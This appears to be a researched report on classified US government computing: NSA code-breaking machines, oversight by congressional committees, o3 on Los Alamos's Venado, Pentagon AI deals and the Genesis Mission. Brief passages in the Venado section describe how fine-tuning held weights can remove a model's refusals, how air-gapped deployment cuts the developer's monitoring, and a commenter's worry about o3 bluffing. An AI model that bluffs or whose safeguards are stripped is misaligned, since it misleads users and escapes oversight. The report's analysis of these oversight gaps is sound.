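WindsorGreen used an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip designed for one task. IBM was redesigning the chip from an earlier machine, WindsorBlue, and shrinking its features from 90 to 32 nanometers. IBM expected at least twice the performance from half the area, and aimed to halve the power. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher who read the papers for The Intercept, thought WindsorGreen would beat every publicly known supercomputer at code-breaking by "many orders of magnitude." But he warned against exaggerating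 what that meant for ordinary users. A machine a hundred times faster can search keys about seven bits longer in the same time, and users can easily add far more bits than that.

Passwords are a better target. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 symbols on a keyboard has 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. A machine making a trillion guesses a second could try them all in under two hours. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, was considering WindsorBlue for this work in 2012, when its password-recovery service faced a growing volume of encrypted material.

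The evidence that WindsorGreen was for the NSA is strong but indirect. The exposed papers name no agency, and the NSA declined to comment. But documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden link the same family of machines to the agency. In them, GCHQ described Cyclops, an apparent predecessor, as a joint NSA and IBM development. Snowden's documents had also revealed WindsorBlue, and in 2014 the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet used one of them to report that Norway's intelligence service had bought a computer based on it. In *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called The Intercept's article "frustratingly short on details." The article does not establish whether IBM finished WindsorGreen or how many the government bought.

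The three cases differ most in how long the existence of the project stayed secret. In all of them the results are still secret.

| | Oak Ridge program | Fort Meade center | WindsorGreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | NSA role secret for about eight years, until 2012 | Public before construction | Secret for up to 12 years, until 2017 |
| Size | Building known; computer's speed still secret | Building's cost and power known; computers still secret | Chip design exposed; number built still unknown |
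| Work | Code-breaking, according to former officials; details secret | Secret beyond the agency's general mission | Code-breaking, according to outside experts |
| What gave it away | Former staff, planning documents | Budget lines | An unprotected drive |

### Who inside the government knows

The public learned of these projects through budgets, leaks and accidents, but the National Security Act requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees, which have about forty members between them, write a bill each year authorizing the agencies' spending. The amounts for individual programs go into a classified annex, and the government publishes only totals. The public saw a detailed breakdown in 2013, when the *Washington Post* reported on a budget that Snowden had leaked. It totaled $52.6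 billion, of which the NSA had requested $10.8 billion.

A special access program is open only to people on that program's list, even if others hold the right clearance. By law, the Pentagon must report on these programs every year to the congressional committees that handle defense policy and spending, and must give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense can leave the most sensitive programs out of the report and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. A similar law covers special access programs in the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work.

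The Oak Ridge program seems to have been known to a similarly small group, whatever its formal category. The former official told Bamford that after the breakthrough, only the chair, vice chair and two staff directors of each intelligence committee knew about it. If that is right, most members of the committees that oversee the NSA did not know what its fastest computer could do.

Briefing a few legislators gives Congress some control. They can question the agency and refuse to fund a program, and officials who must brief them have to prepare a justification. But the legislators depend on the agency for nearly everything they know about the program. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote privately to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret NSA surveillance program. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not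 fully evaluate the program because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. Legislators briefed on a secret AI model would likewise have to judge, without independent experts to test it, how capable it was and how well its developers could control it.

Members of Congress who are not briefed may have to rely on press reports. At a hearing days after the *Wired* article appeared, Representative Hank Johnson read out its claims about domestic eavesdropping and asked the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, whether they were true. Alexander denied them. Bamford complained that Congress was taking its questions from a magazine when it could have called the agency's whistleblowers to testify.

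Notification is therefore a check on spending and, to a lesser extent, on legality. It is a weak check on technical judgment and gives the public no say. Members who object to a secret program can try to cut its funds, but they can't lawfully tell voters why.

### How far the precedent reaches

Code-breaking machines use a lot of power, as AI clusters do, but their work is divided differently. In a key search, each chip tests its own range of keys and sends a result only if it finds the right one. Thousands of chips can therefore work for weeks with almost no communication, even in separate buildings. Pretraining requires constant communication between chips. A chip like WindsorGreen's would be useless for it, because it can do little except the operations for which IBM designed it. The Oak Ridge machine would have been more flexible if it really resembled Jaguar, but Jaguar's ordinary processors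 were poorly suited to AI.

WindsorGreen shows that a government can develop an advanced custom chip with a large company for years without the public finding out. That would be harder to repeat with AI chips. IBM had its own chip factories in the United States at the time. Today the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and a frontier training run would need tens of thousands of them. The government could buy standard chips instead, but the supplier would know about the order.

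The NSA's projects were also small by today's AI industry standards. Companies are planning campuses of a gigawatt or more, compared with Fort Meade's 60 megawatts. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported on a planned data center hub at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah. Its price is more than a hundred times that of the Fort Meade building, though the two figures may not cover the same things. A project on that scale could not be passed off as a laboratory annex with an unremarkable name. Satellite images and power-grid records would also give outsiders more evidence of it.

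Oak Ridge's new building falls between these extremes. Its 70 to 100 megawatts could power tens of thousands of AI chips, and the public might not learn what was inside. The laboratory describes it as space for data analysis and high-performance computing, so the unnamed sponsor could install AI chips without changing the published description. The sponsor could also pay for them through a classified budget that only a few members of Congress see in detail.

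## Venado and the Pentagon's training plan: company models on classified systems

Since 2025 the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon have run companies' AI models on classified systems, and the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train those models further on secret data. The best-documented of these systems is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

### Venado moves from open science to secret work

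Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024. HPE built the machine around Nvidia chips. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a CPU to a GPU of the H100's generation, and 920 CPU-only superchips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The CPU-only chips add little to AI work, so Venado amounts to roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 17 times as many AI chips.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops. This figure probably counts 8-bit operations, since 2,560 GPUs performing 4,000 trillion of them a second each come to 10.2 exaflops. It almost certainly uses a different precision from El Capitan's figure, which is less than a fifth as large. On the TOP500's 64-bit test, Venado ranked 19th in August 2025.

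Venado spent its first year on open research in materials, disease and power grids, some of which involved training AI. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one team trained models that predict the energy of atoms and the forces on them from their positions, and hoped eventually to train a single model that could describe any material. A researcher on another project wanted to combine the laboratory's own foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) with AI agents, and called the idea a "ChatGPT for science."

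On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models would run on Venado. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model in its o-series, which reasons through problems at length before answering. Los Alamos had already helped test o1's reasoning. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that Venado would move to a classified network, where staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

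Accounts differ on when Venado moved. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), which Los Alamos National Laboratory first published on May 8, describes the move as already under way. In it, Mark Chadwick, the associate director responsible for computing, said the laboratory had always planned the move and that rapid progress in AI had hastened it. Vox dates the move to August and reports that researchers used OpenAI's model for a wide range of scientific work before then. On August 28 the laboratory announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3, the newest o-series model OpenAI had supplied.

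The laboratory's stated uses include research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said in the agency's version of the announcement (NNSA, 2025) that the NNSA was using its computers and AI to analyze diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help find a less reactive high explosive, or cheaper and safer ways to manufacture weapon parts. The laboratory has not published results that would show whether o3 helped with any of these uses.

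People at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Officials did not let the reporter type a question into it.

The move cut off open projects that had been using the machine. Los Alamos is replacing that capacity with another computer, Vision, which will run scientific work that is less secret, while Mission serves the weapons program. El Capitan's change of networks caused less disruption because Livermore had planned a short open period and had Tuolumne ready for the researchers who stayed outside the classified network.

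### How a company's model gets onto an isolated machine

According to Vox, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's announcements do not describe the delivery, so the account rests on this one article, published almost a year later by a reporter who had interviewed the people in charge of Venado.

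The guards were presumably protecting OpenAI's property, since nothing about o3 was a government secret at that point. A thief with the briefcases could have run the company's best reasoning model without paying for it.

A trained model is a set of files, so it can be physically delivered and run without a connection to its developer. ChatGPT's answers are normally computed in a distant data center, but a laboratory with the model's weights, the software that runs them and enough GPU memory can do the same computation in its own building. Venado uses standard Nvidia GPUs of a kind that AI companies also use, so OpenAI had little need to adapt its software.

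The copy of OpenAI's model on Venado stays the same, faults included, until the laboratory accepts a new delivery. OpenAI can replace a faulty version on its own servers overnight. The copy on Venado also has no internet access, so it lacks information about events and research after its delivery unless users supply the documents.

The larger change is that OpenAI can see less of how its model is used. On its own servers, the company can record questions and answers, run automatic filters for misuse, suspend users and withdraw the model. The questions that weapons scientists put to o3 on Venado are classified, and OpenAI has no connection to the system through which it could collect them. The company learns only what the laboratory chooses to tell OpenAI staff who have clearances. It is unclear from the announcements whether any OpenAI employee may examine how people use the model.

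Some of the company's safeguards do stay with the model. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on Venado, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning. A contract might forbid that, but OpenAI would have no independent way to check. Filters that run as separate programs work only if the laboratory installs them and leaves them on.

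Errors are also harder to study. In the comments on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, where an AI researcher drew attention to the Vox article, one commenter worried less about a rebellious AI than about o3's habit of bluffing, and hoped the laboratory used it only for tasks whose answers people could check. A company normally finds such faults by looking at large numbers of real conversations. On Venado, the laboratory has to find them itself, and the examples may be too secret to send to the company.

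The public knows that Venado exists, how many chips it has and which model it runs. As with El Capitan, the public doesn't know what work the laboratory does on it. But in Venado's case, a private company knows exactly which model the government received. OpenAI could not describe how the laboratory uses o3, but it could tell a regulator or a congressional committee that it had handed over a copy.

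### Classified clouds

Most government offices do not own a supercomputer like Venado, but they can rent computing from a classified cloud, a set of data centers that a company runs for secret work and keeps separate from the public internet. The company can install AI models there for many customers at once.

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud of this kind, set up with Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is the first cloud authorized to process Secret/Restricted Data across the nuclear weapons enterprise. The NNSA wants to connect its laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts, so designers and manufacturers can use the same tools. The cloud will also host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for AI in science.

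The NNSA's press release about its cloud does not give the number of chips, their location or their power use. The cloud's planned work includes digital engineering, simulation and data analysis. The NNSA's supercomputers appear in a world ranking, but the cloud's size is undisclosed, so it counts as a secret machine even though its existence is public.

The same day, AWS announced a secret cloud for defense contractors and up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies, according to Konkel (2026), *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. Credits make an agency's computing harder to trace through its spending, because the agency can use a large amount before it pays for any. But the supplier knows how much computing it has provided. Amazon would have to buy, power and house the chips, and its employees would notice an order for tens of thousands of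 chips.

A cloud that serves many small customers is also poorly suited to pretraining, because its chips may sit in several buildings without the fast links that pretraining needs. AWS could build a tightly linked cluster inside a classified cloud, as cloud companies do for AI developers, but the NNSA's announcement does not mention one.

### The Pentagon changes suppliers

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, had come to depend on a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. In February 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told technology executives that the military wanted frontier models on networks at every classification level, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, which cites Reuters. The military also wanted fewer restrictions on their use.

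Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes." When the talks broke down, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from work done by the Pentagon and its contractors.

The argument over contract terms matters more on a classified network, where a company may have little to rely on beyond the contract and the customer's word. When a company serves a model from its own data center, it can watch for forbidden uses and stop them. The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Anthropic's position would have given the company some say over uses that it might never be able to observe.

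On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Oracle was missing from the morning's press release, and the chief technology officer's office added it later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Reflection is a startup that develops open models. Several of the others mainly sell chips or cloud services, so the agreements probably cover computers as well as models.

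The companies will deploy in computing environments that the Pentagon classes as Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security categories. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The release describes the purpose as "lawful operational use," close to the wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions.

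Michael told reporters that by September 10, about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reports that users of Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. Michael said they liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, so this is weak evidence about which model works best.

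Anthropic challenged the designation in two court cases, because the department had used two laws. By Michael's account, a federal court in California had already ruled in one. The other was still before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had not suspended the designation. The government's attitude to the company was not entirely fixed, however. In May Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, "a separate national security moment" (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

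Unclassified use has also grown. The department's portal, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August. The portal is a poor guide to what commercial models can do. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, partly because users of the portal cannot build AI agents or connect it to their email.

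In July 2026 Senator Warren's office pressed the Defense Department on misuse of the AI tools and on how little it tells Congress and the public about their use (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The letter takes its list of companies and the type of network from the Pentagon's own press release. Outsiders therefore know which companies supply the models, but not how many chips run them or for what purpose.

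### The plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon has so far described its classified AI systems as reading secret documents, which does not change the models' weights. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the department was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls the report the first known indication of such a plan for language models. Earlier contracts covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

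Under the plan, a company would provide a copy of its model to be trained on classified material in data centers that the government had accredited for secret work. The original would stay with the company and would not be trained on this material, so the version the public uses would not absorb any secrets. Because this is fine-tuning, the data center would not have to be very large.

The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the AI company's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. This would make training harder, because developers normally read samples of the training data and the model's answers to find out why a run went badly. Cleared government staff or contractors would have to do much of this instead. It is unclear from the summary who would own the finished weights, which would combine the company's most valuable property with the government's secrets.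 The company could hardly move them to its own systems, and the government might need the company's permission to give them to another supplier.

Before using secret data, the department intends to test how well models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The test can show whether the extra training is worth the risk. If a model trained on thousands of labeled images is no better at finding aircraft than the original model with a few examples in its prompt, there is little reason to train it on classified images. Because the test uses no secret data, it cannot show how well the department will keep secrets.

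The main worry is that training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model. Language models can repeat passages from their training data, and a user may draw out facts without knowing which document they came from. This makes need-to-know rules hard to enforce. A program that retrieves documents can check a user's clearance before opening each file. In a trained model, every training document has slightly changed the same set of weights, and there is no reliable way to remove a document's influence for some users but not others.

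The simplest remedy is to restrict the model to people who may see everything in its training data, but that excludes many people who would find it useful. The department could instead train a separate copy for each group of people with the same access, but this costs more and leaves each copy with less to learn from. It could also train the model only on widely shared secrets and use retrieval for the rest. In each case, it would have to guard the weights as carefully as the most sensitive document used in training, because someone who stole them could, with some effort, extract part of the training data.

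The discussions had not led to an announced start to training by September 2026. The May agreements concerned deployment, and officials at the September conference talked about changing suppliers and using the models. Vincent's report describes the versions on GenAI.mil as tuned for the military or the government. That could mean fine-tuning or only special settings and instructions, but the portal is for unclassified work. The department may have begun a classified trial without announcing it, since it would have little reason to publicize one. The data center, the chips and the companies' involvement already have another explanation, so they would not necessarily reveal a trial.

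### Evidence of pretraining on classified systems

Running or fine-tuning a company's model is a much smaller task than pretraining a frontier model, because the company's model already has nearly all of its general abilities. A government that pretrains its own model also needs engineers who have managed such a run before.

| Activity on US classified systems | Effect on the weights | Public status |
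|---|---|---|
| Running a company's model | None | Documented: o3 on Venado, ChatGPT and Grok on Maven |
| Giving a model classified documents to read | None | Documented |
| Fine-tuning a company's model on classified data | Adjusts them | Under discussion at the Pentagon in March 2026; no announced start |
| Pretraining a frontier model | Creates them from random numbers | No public evidence |

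The few published statements that might suggest pretraining are weak evidence of it. In the August 2025 announcement, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck called Venado a "frontier AI factory," but he was praising his own company's product, and the announcement itself describes Venado as running OpenAI's models. The laboratory does have foundation models, but the ones it has described are for scientific problems, such as how materials behave. Vox also reports that the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests are "now training data" for AI. If that wording is exact, Los Alamos has trained something on Restricted Data, most likely specialized networks that predict how a weapon or material behaves, like those Livermore trains on its simulations. The records would be far too narrow to teach a model general language or programming.

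Venado's size also makes it poorly suited to training a leading model. With nobody else using the machine and its 2,560 GPUs running at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost four months. Leading developers' runs are now many times larger. Grider's account of overwhelming demand suggests that the three laboratories would not have given up the machine for four months.

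Officials also talk as if they expect to get their models from companies. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here," which he thought was a first on that scale. Michael wants several suppliers because the leading model changes from month to month. Buying models lets the government switch to better ones instead of repeatedly pretraining its own to keep up.

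The dispute with Anthropic gives a reason to think the opposite. A government that owns its model does not have to negotiate over how it may use the model, and cannot lose access because a supplier objects. Moving about 90 percent of the classified work to other companies took the Pentagon more than half a year. Still, it responded to the dispute by signing agreements with eight suppliers, and none of the announcements mentions building a government model.

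A government that wanted a secret model more capable than the public ones could also start from a company's weights. The company would do the pretraining on its own computers, where it attracts no special attention, and the government would continue the training on a classified system. This further training can be large in scale, particularly if the model practices on tasks with checkable answers, so it might make the model much more capable. The company could also supply a model it had not released, in which case outsiders would not know even the starting point. The government would still need the company's consent or have to steal the weights. If the company consented, the people who prepared and delivered the weights would know the government had them.

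## The Genesis Mission: a public government AI program with a classified part

The Genesis Mission is a US government program that applies AI to science, energy and national security. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Energy Department in charge. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The Pentagon's agreements bring companies' models onto its networks, but the Energy Department could also train its own models, because it has supercomputers, decades of scientific data and the staff to do it. Some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so part of the program is classified.

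### The executive order

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an "integrated AI platform" built on the government's scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

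The order names this system the American Science and Security Platform. The platform must provide supercomputers and secure cloud computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference," along with data, software and automated laboratories. That phrase is the closest the order comes to authorizing a large government model, but it only describes what the computers must be able to do. It doesn't specify a model's size or require anyone to train a particular one. The order does call for "domain-specific" models, meaning models for a single field such as fusion or biotechnology.

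The order provided no money. It gave the Energy Secretary 90 days to identify computers the government already had or could use through industry partners. The secretary also had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days (until August 21, 2026) to try to show the platform working on one of those challenges.

In practice the platform mostly connects existing machines. Its main component is the American Science Cloud, which, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*, links the department's computers, experiments and data so that scientists can train models and run simulations across its laboratories. The cloud makes it easier for researchers to use machines at other laboratories, but it does not combine those machines into one computer for pretraining. The largest model Genesis could comfortably train therefore depends on its largest single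 machine.

Classified work was part of the plan from the start. The order lists "national security sites" and production plants among the program's resources, and requires the department to follow classification rules and vet outside collaborators. The Energy Secretary must also report each year on the platform's capabilities and results to the President, through the science adviser and the budget director. The first report was due on November 24, 2026. The order does not require the department to publish the reports or send them to Congress.

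### Six machines at three laboratories

The department announced the main Genesis computers in October 2025, about a month before the order. They are at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, at Oak Ridge and at Los Alamos.

| Machine | Site | AI chips | Companies involved | Planned date | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | 2026 | No, open science |
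| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia, first Blackwell, later Rubin | Nvidia, Oracle | Not announced with the machine | No, open science |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | AMD, Oracle, HPE | Early 2026 | No |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, number not announced | AMD, HPE | 2028 | No |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin, number not announced | Nvidia, HPE | 2027 to 2028 | Yes, from March 2028 |
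| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin, number not announced | Nvidia, HPE | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly less secret research |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* calls Solstice the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. Equinox was due first, in the first half of 2026, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*. In May 2026, Nvidia's Ian Buck said at a policy conference that Equinox was "being stood up now," according to the news-summary site gentic.news. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility still describes both machines as in the early stages of development. Nvidia is also building three smaller machines for Argonne (Tara, Minerva and Janus), about which little is public.

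Of Oak Ridge's two machines, Lux is a cluster for AI, and Discovery is a general scientific supercomputer that HPE is building on the same product line as Mission and Vision, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*.

Los Alamos plans to put Mission on the weapons side, but not Vision. Other accounts can mislead readers about which machine will do secret work. SiliconANGLE (2025) described both as designed for national security, and NNSA (2026) did not say in its joint announcement which is for classified work. "National security" is a broader label than "classified," since much research on materials or biological threats is not secret.

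The NNSA said that Los Alamos would begin testing its first Vera Rubin server, which contains Nvidia's new Vera CPUs, in the summer of 2026. Its announcement emphasized memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its data. Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of physics simulations, so the emphasis fits a machine that the laboratory will use primarily for weapons simulation. The NNSA also said the system would run AI agents.

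### Machines that vendors help pay for

The NNSA paid for El Capitan, but the department is getting some of the Genesis machines through co-investment. The government provides a site, a vendor pays for some or all of the hardware, and both use the machine. When the department announced its partnership with AMD in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility also describes Solstice and Equinox as public-private partnerships.

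The vendor gets a prominent customer and a powered building on federal land at a time when electricity for data centers is scarce. The department gets new chips years earlier than it would through its normal process of specifying a machine, waiting for bids and asking Congress for the money. CORAL-2, the purchase that produced El Capitan, took most of a decade.

Co-investment also leaves the public with less information. Congress reviewed the spending on El Capitan, but money that Oracle or Nvidia spends on a machine does not pass through the federal budget. The contract may contain the vendor's commercial secrets, and sharing a machine raises the question of who runs what. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large systems, wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located and what research it was for, though the official announcements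 place it at Argonne.

Any estimate of what the government could train depends on this unknown split. If Oracle kept half of Solstice's chips for its own customers, the department could use only 50,000 of them, and a training run would take twice as long. An observer could not tell the government's work from a company's by the building's electricity use.

Shared ownership would make it harder for a government to hide a training run. The vendor's engineers may operate the hardware, and its other customers may use the same building, so the department would have to separate a classified project from both. Lockwood thinks that Equinox will be an Oracle "Dedicated Region," a product in which Oracle installs and runs a section of its cloud inside a customer's data center. A weapons laboratory would want much tighter control than this arrangement provides.

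A secret program might still be funded in the same way. A company could buy chips in the ordinary course of business and give an agency part of their capacity, and the budget would show little or nothing. Nvidia has publicly made a related pledge of $1 billion over five years to university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government needs, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia does not say how it will divide the money among them.

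### How to read "5,000 exaflops"

Buck said in May that Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would deliver 5,000 exaflops. That is about 2,900 times El Capitan's best-known score of 1.742 exaflops, but the ratio is a very poor guide to the machines' relative speed.

The El Capitan and Solstice figures count different kinds of arithmetic. El Capitan's is a measured result at 64-bit precision, while Solstice's is a theoretical maximum of 5,000 exaflops across 100,000 GPUs, or 50 petaflops each (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). That matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit inference on its Rubin GPUs, which StorageReview reports as 3.6 exaflops for a rack of 72. TechSpot reports 100 petaflops for a pair. So the Solstice figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for many AI calculations but not for simulating a warhead.

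Wccftech lists Rubin's speed at higher precisions, which allows a fairer comparison. The El Capitan figures below are also theoretical maximums, and the 16-bit figure is based on AMD's rating of about 0.98 petaflops for each of the machine's 44,544 chips.

| Precision | One Rubin GPU | Solstice (100,000 GPUs) | El Capitan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 50 petaflops | 5,000 exaflops | No 4-bit rating | None |
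| 16-bit | 4 petaflops | 400 exaflops | About 44 exaflops | About 9 |
| 64-bit | 0.033 petaflops | 3.3 exaflops | 2.79 exaflops | About 1.2 |

The 16-bit row is the best guide to AI training, although developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers for part of the work. By that measure, Solstice would be about nine times as powerful as El Capitan, equivalent to roughly 400,000 H100s. The two would be close in speed for conventional simulation. Nvidia also quotes a second 64-bit speed for Rubin, 0.2 petaflops, that applies only to matrix multiplication. Because the TOP500 test consists largely of matrix multiplication, Solstice might beat El Capitan on that test by more than the table suggests.

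Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would normally allow about four times as many operations, but Nvidia's 4-bit figure is 12.5 times its 16-bit figure. The 4-bit figure therefore probably depends on other shortcuts too, and a training run would not get the same benefit.

The same arithmetic helps identify which chip Solstice will use. The October 2025 announcements, including Argonne National Laboratory's, specified 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia put Solstice and Equinox together at 2,200 exaflops, or 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs. SiliconANGLE credited all 2,200 exaflops to Solstice. Twenty petaflops is the 4-bit speed of the Blackwell Ultra chip, so Nvidia was already counting in 4-bit operations. With Blackwells, Solstice would therefore reach about 2,000 exaflops. A figure of 5,000 requires Rubin, the chip that Buck named in May. Rubin is probably the current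 plan, though the evidence is a summary of one talk, and Lockwood's notes still list Blackwell.

### The money and the projects

The department's first large Genesis announcement, in December 2025, totaled $320 million. Much of that went to things other than the platform, although people sometimes describe the full amount as the platform's cost. Lockwood's breakdown lists $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which develops shared AI tools for the laboratories. Another $79 million went to a long-running program for scientific software, and $16 million to a fusion experiment in San Diego. Lockwood argues that the department was relabeling existing research money as Genesis funding.

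Lockwood makes the same complaint about the $293 million in research grants that the department offered in March 2026. By that account, the department took the money from its own research offices and then made their scientists compete to win it back. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil denies the program is diverting research funds. Both could be partly right, since a budget's total can stay the same while its purposes change. Little of this money was new, which is the important point for the question of a large government model.

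The department received more than 5,000 proposals. Gil called this a department record and about two and a half times the response to the next largest call, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (June 2026). On July 22 the department announced 278 winners. National laboratories lead 87 of the projects and universities 168, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026), which leaves 23 for other organizations. At the announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that federal commitments to expand Genesis exceeded $5 billion, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026).

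The individual grants are small. According to Lockwood, first-phase awards are worth less than $1 million each and last six to nine months, and later awards are worth about $5 million over several years. At El Capitan's price of about $13,500 per chip, $1 million would buy 74 chips. That is enough to fine-tune a model on laboratory data or build an AI agent to run an experiment, but far too little for a frontier pretraining run.

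In October 2026 eleven companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic also contributed, although the Pentagon was treating it as a supply-chain risk. These pledges are hard to value because each company sets the price of its own credits. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits and $20 million in technical help, according to Burt.

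Genesis still rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Gil told Axios that the program needs Congress to appropriate more money for research and to write the program into law. Until then, the department has to fund Genesis from programs that Congress approved for other purposes, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out what Genesis costs.

### What is public about the classified part

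Most public information about the NNSA's classified AI work concerns its cloud for nuclear weapons information, o3 on Venado and the plans for Mission. Lockwood's notes also list the department's request to outside organizations for ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security," with replies due in January 2026. According to Burt, one of the program's official challenges is to speed up the design of weapons systems.

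These disclosures do not show what the models do, which secret data they use, or how many people and chips the work takes. The list of 278 projects is little help, because universities lead most of them and would rarely lead work involving Restricted Data. Classified projects probably get their money from the NNSA's own weapons budget, as El Capitan did, so the $5 billion in federal commitments is no guide to the size of the classified part. It could be a few pilot projects or a large share of the weapons laboratories' computing.

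NNSA officials use the Genesis name for work that would have gone ahead without it. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, said that the mission "calls for exactly these kinds of partnerships" when he described the Mission and Vision supercomputers, but the laboratory had chosen its suppliers before the order existed. The broad name could also serve as cover. If a reporter asked why a weapons laboratory was buying thousands of GPUs, officials could truthfully answer "the Genesis Mission" without revealing what the GPUs were for.

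### The Manhattan Project comparison

The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project," the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. According to McKenzie, officials have also compared the scale of Genesis to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, limited the comparison to urgency, citing foreign competition and rapid progress in AI.

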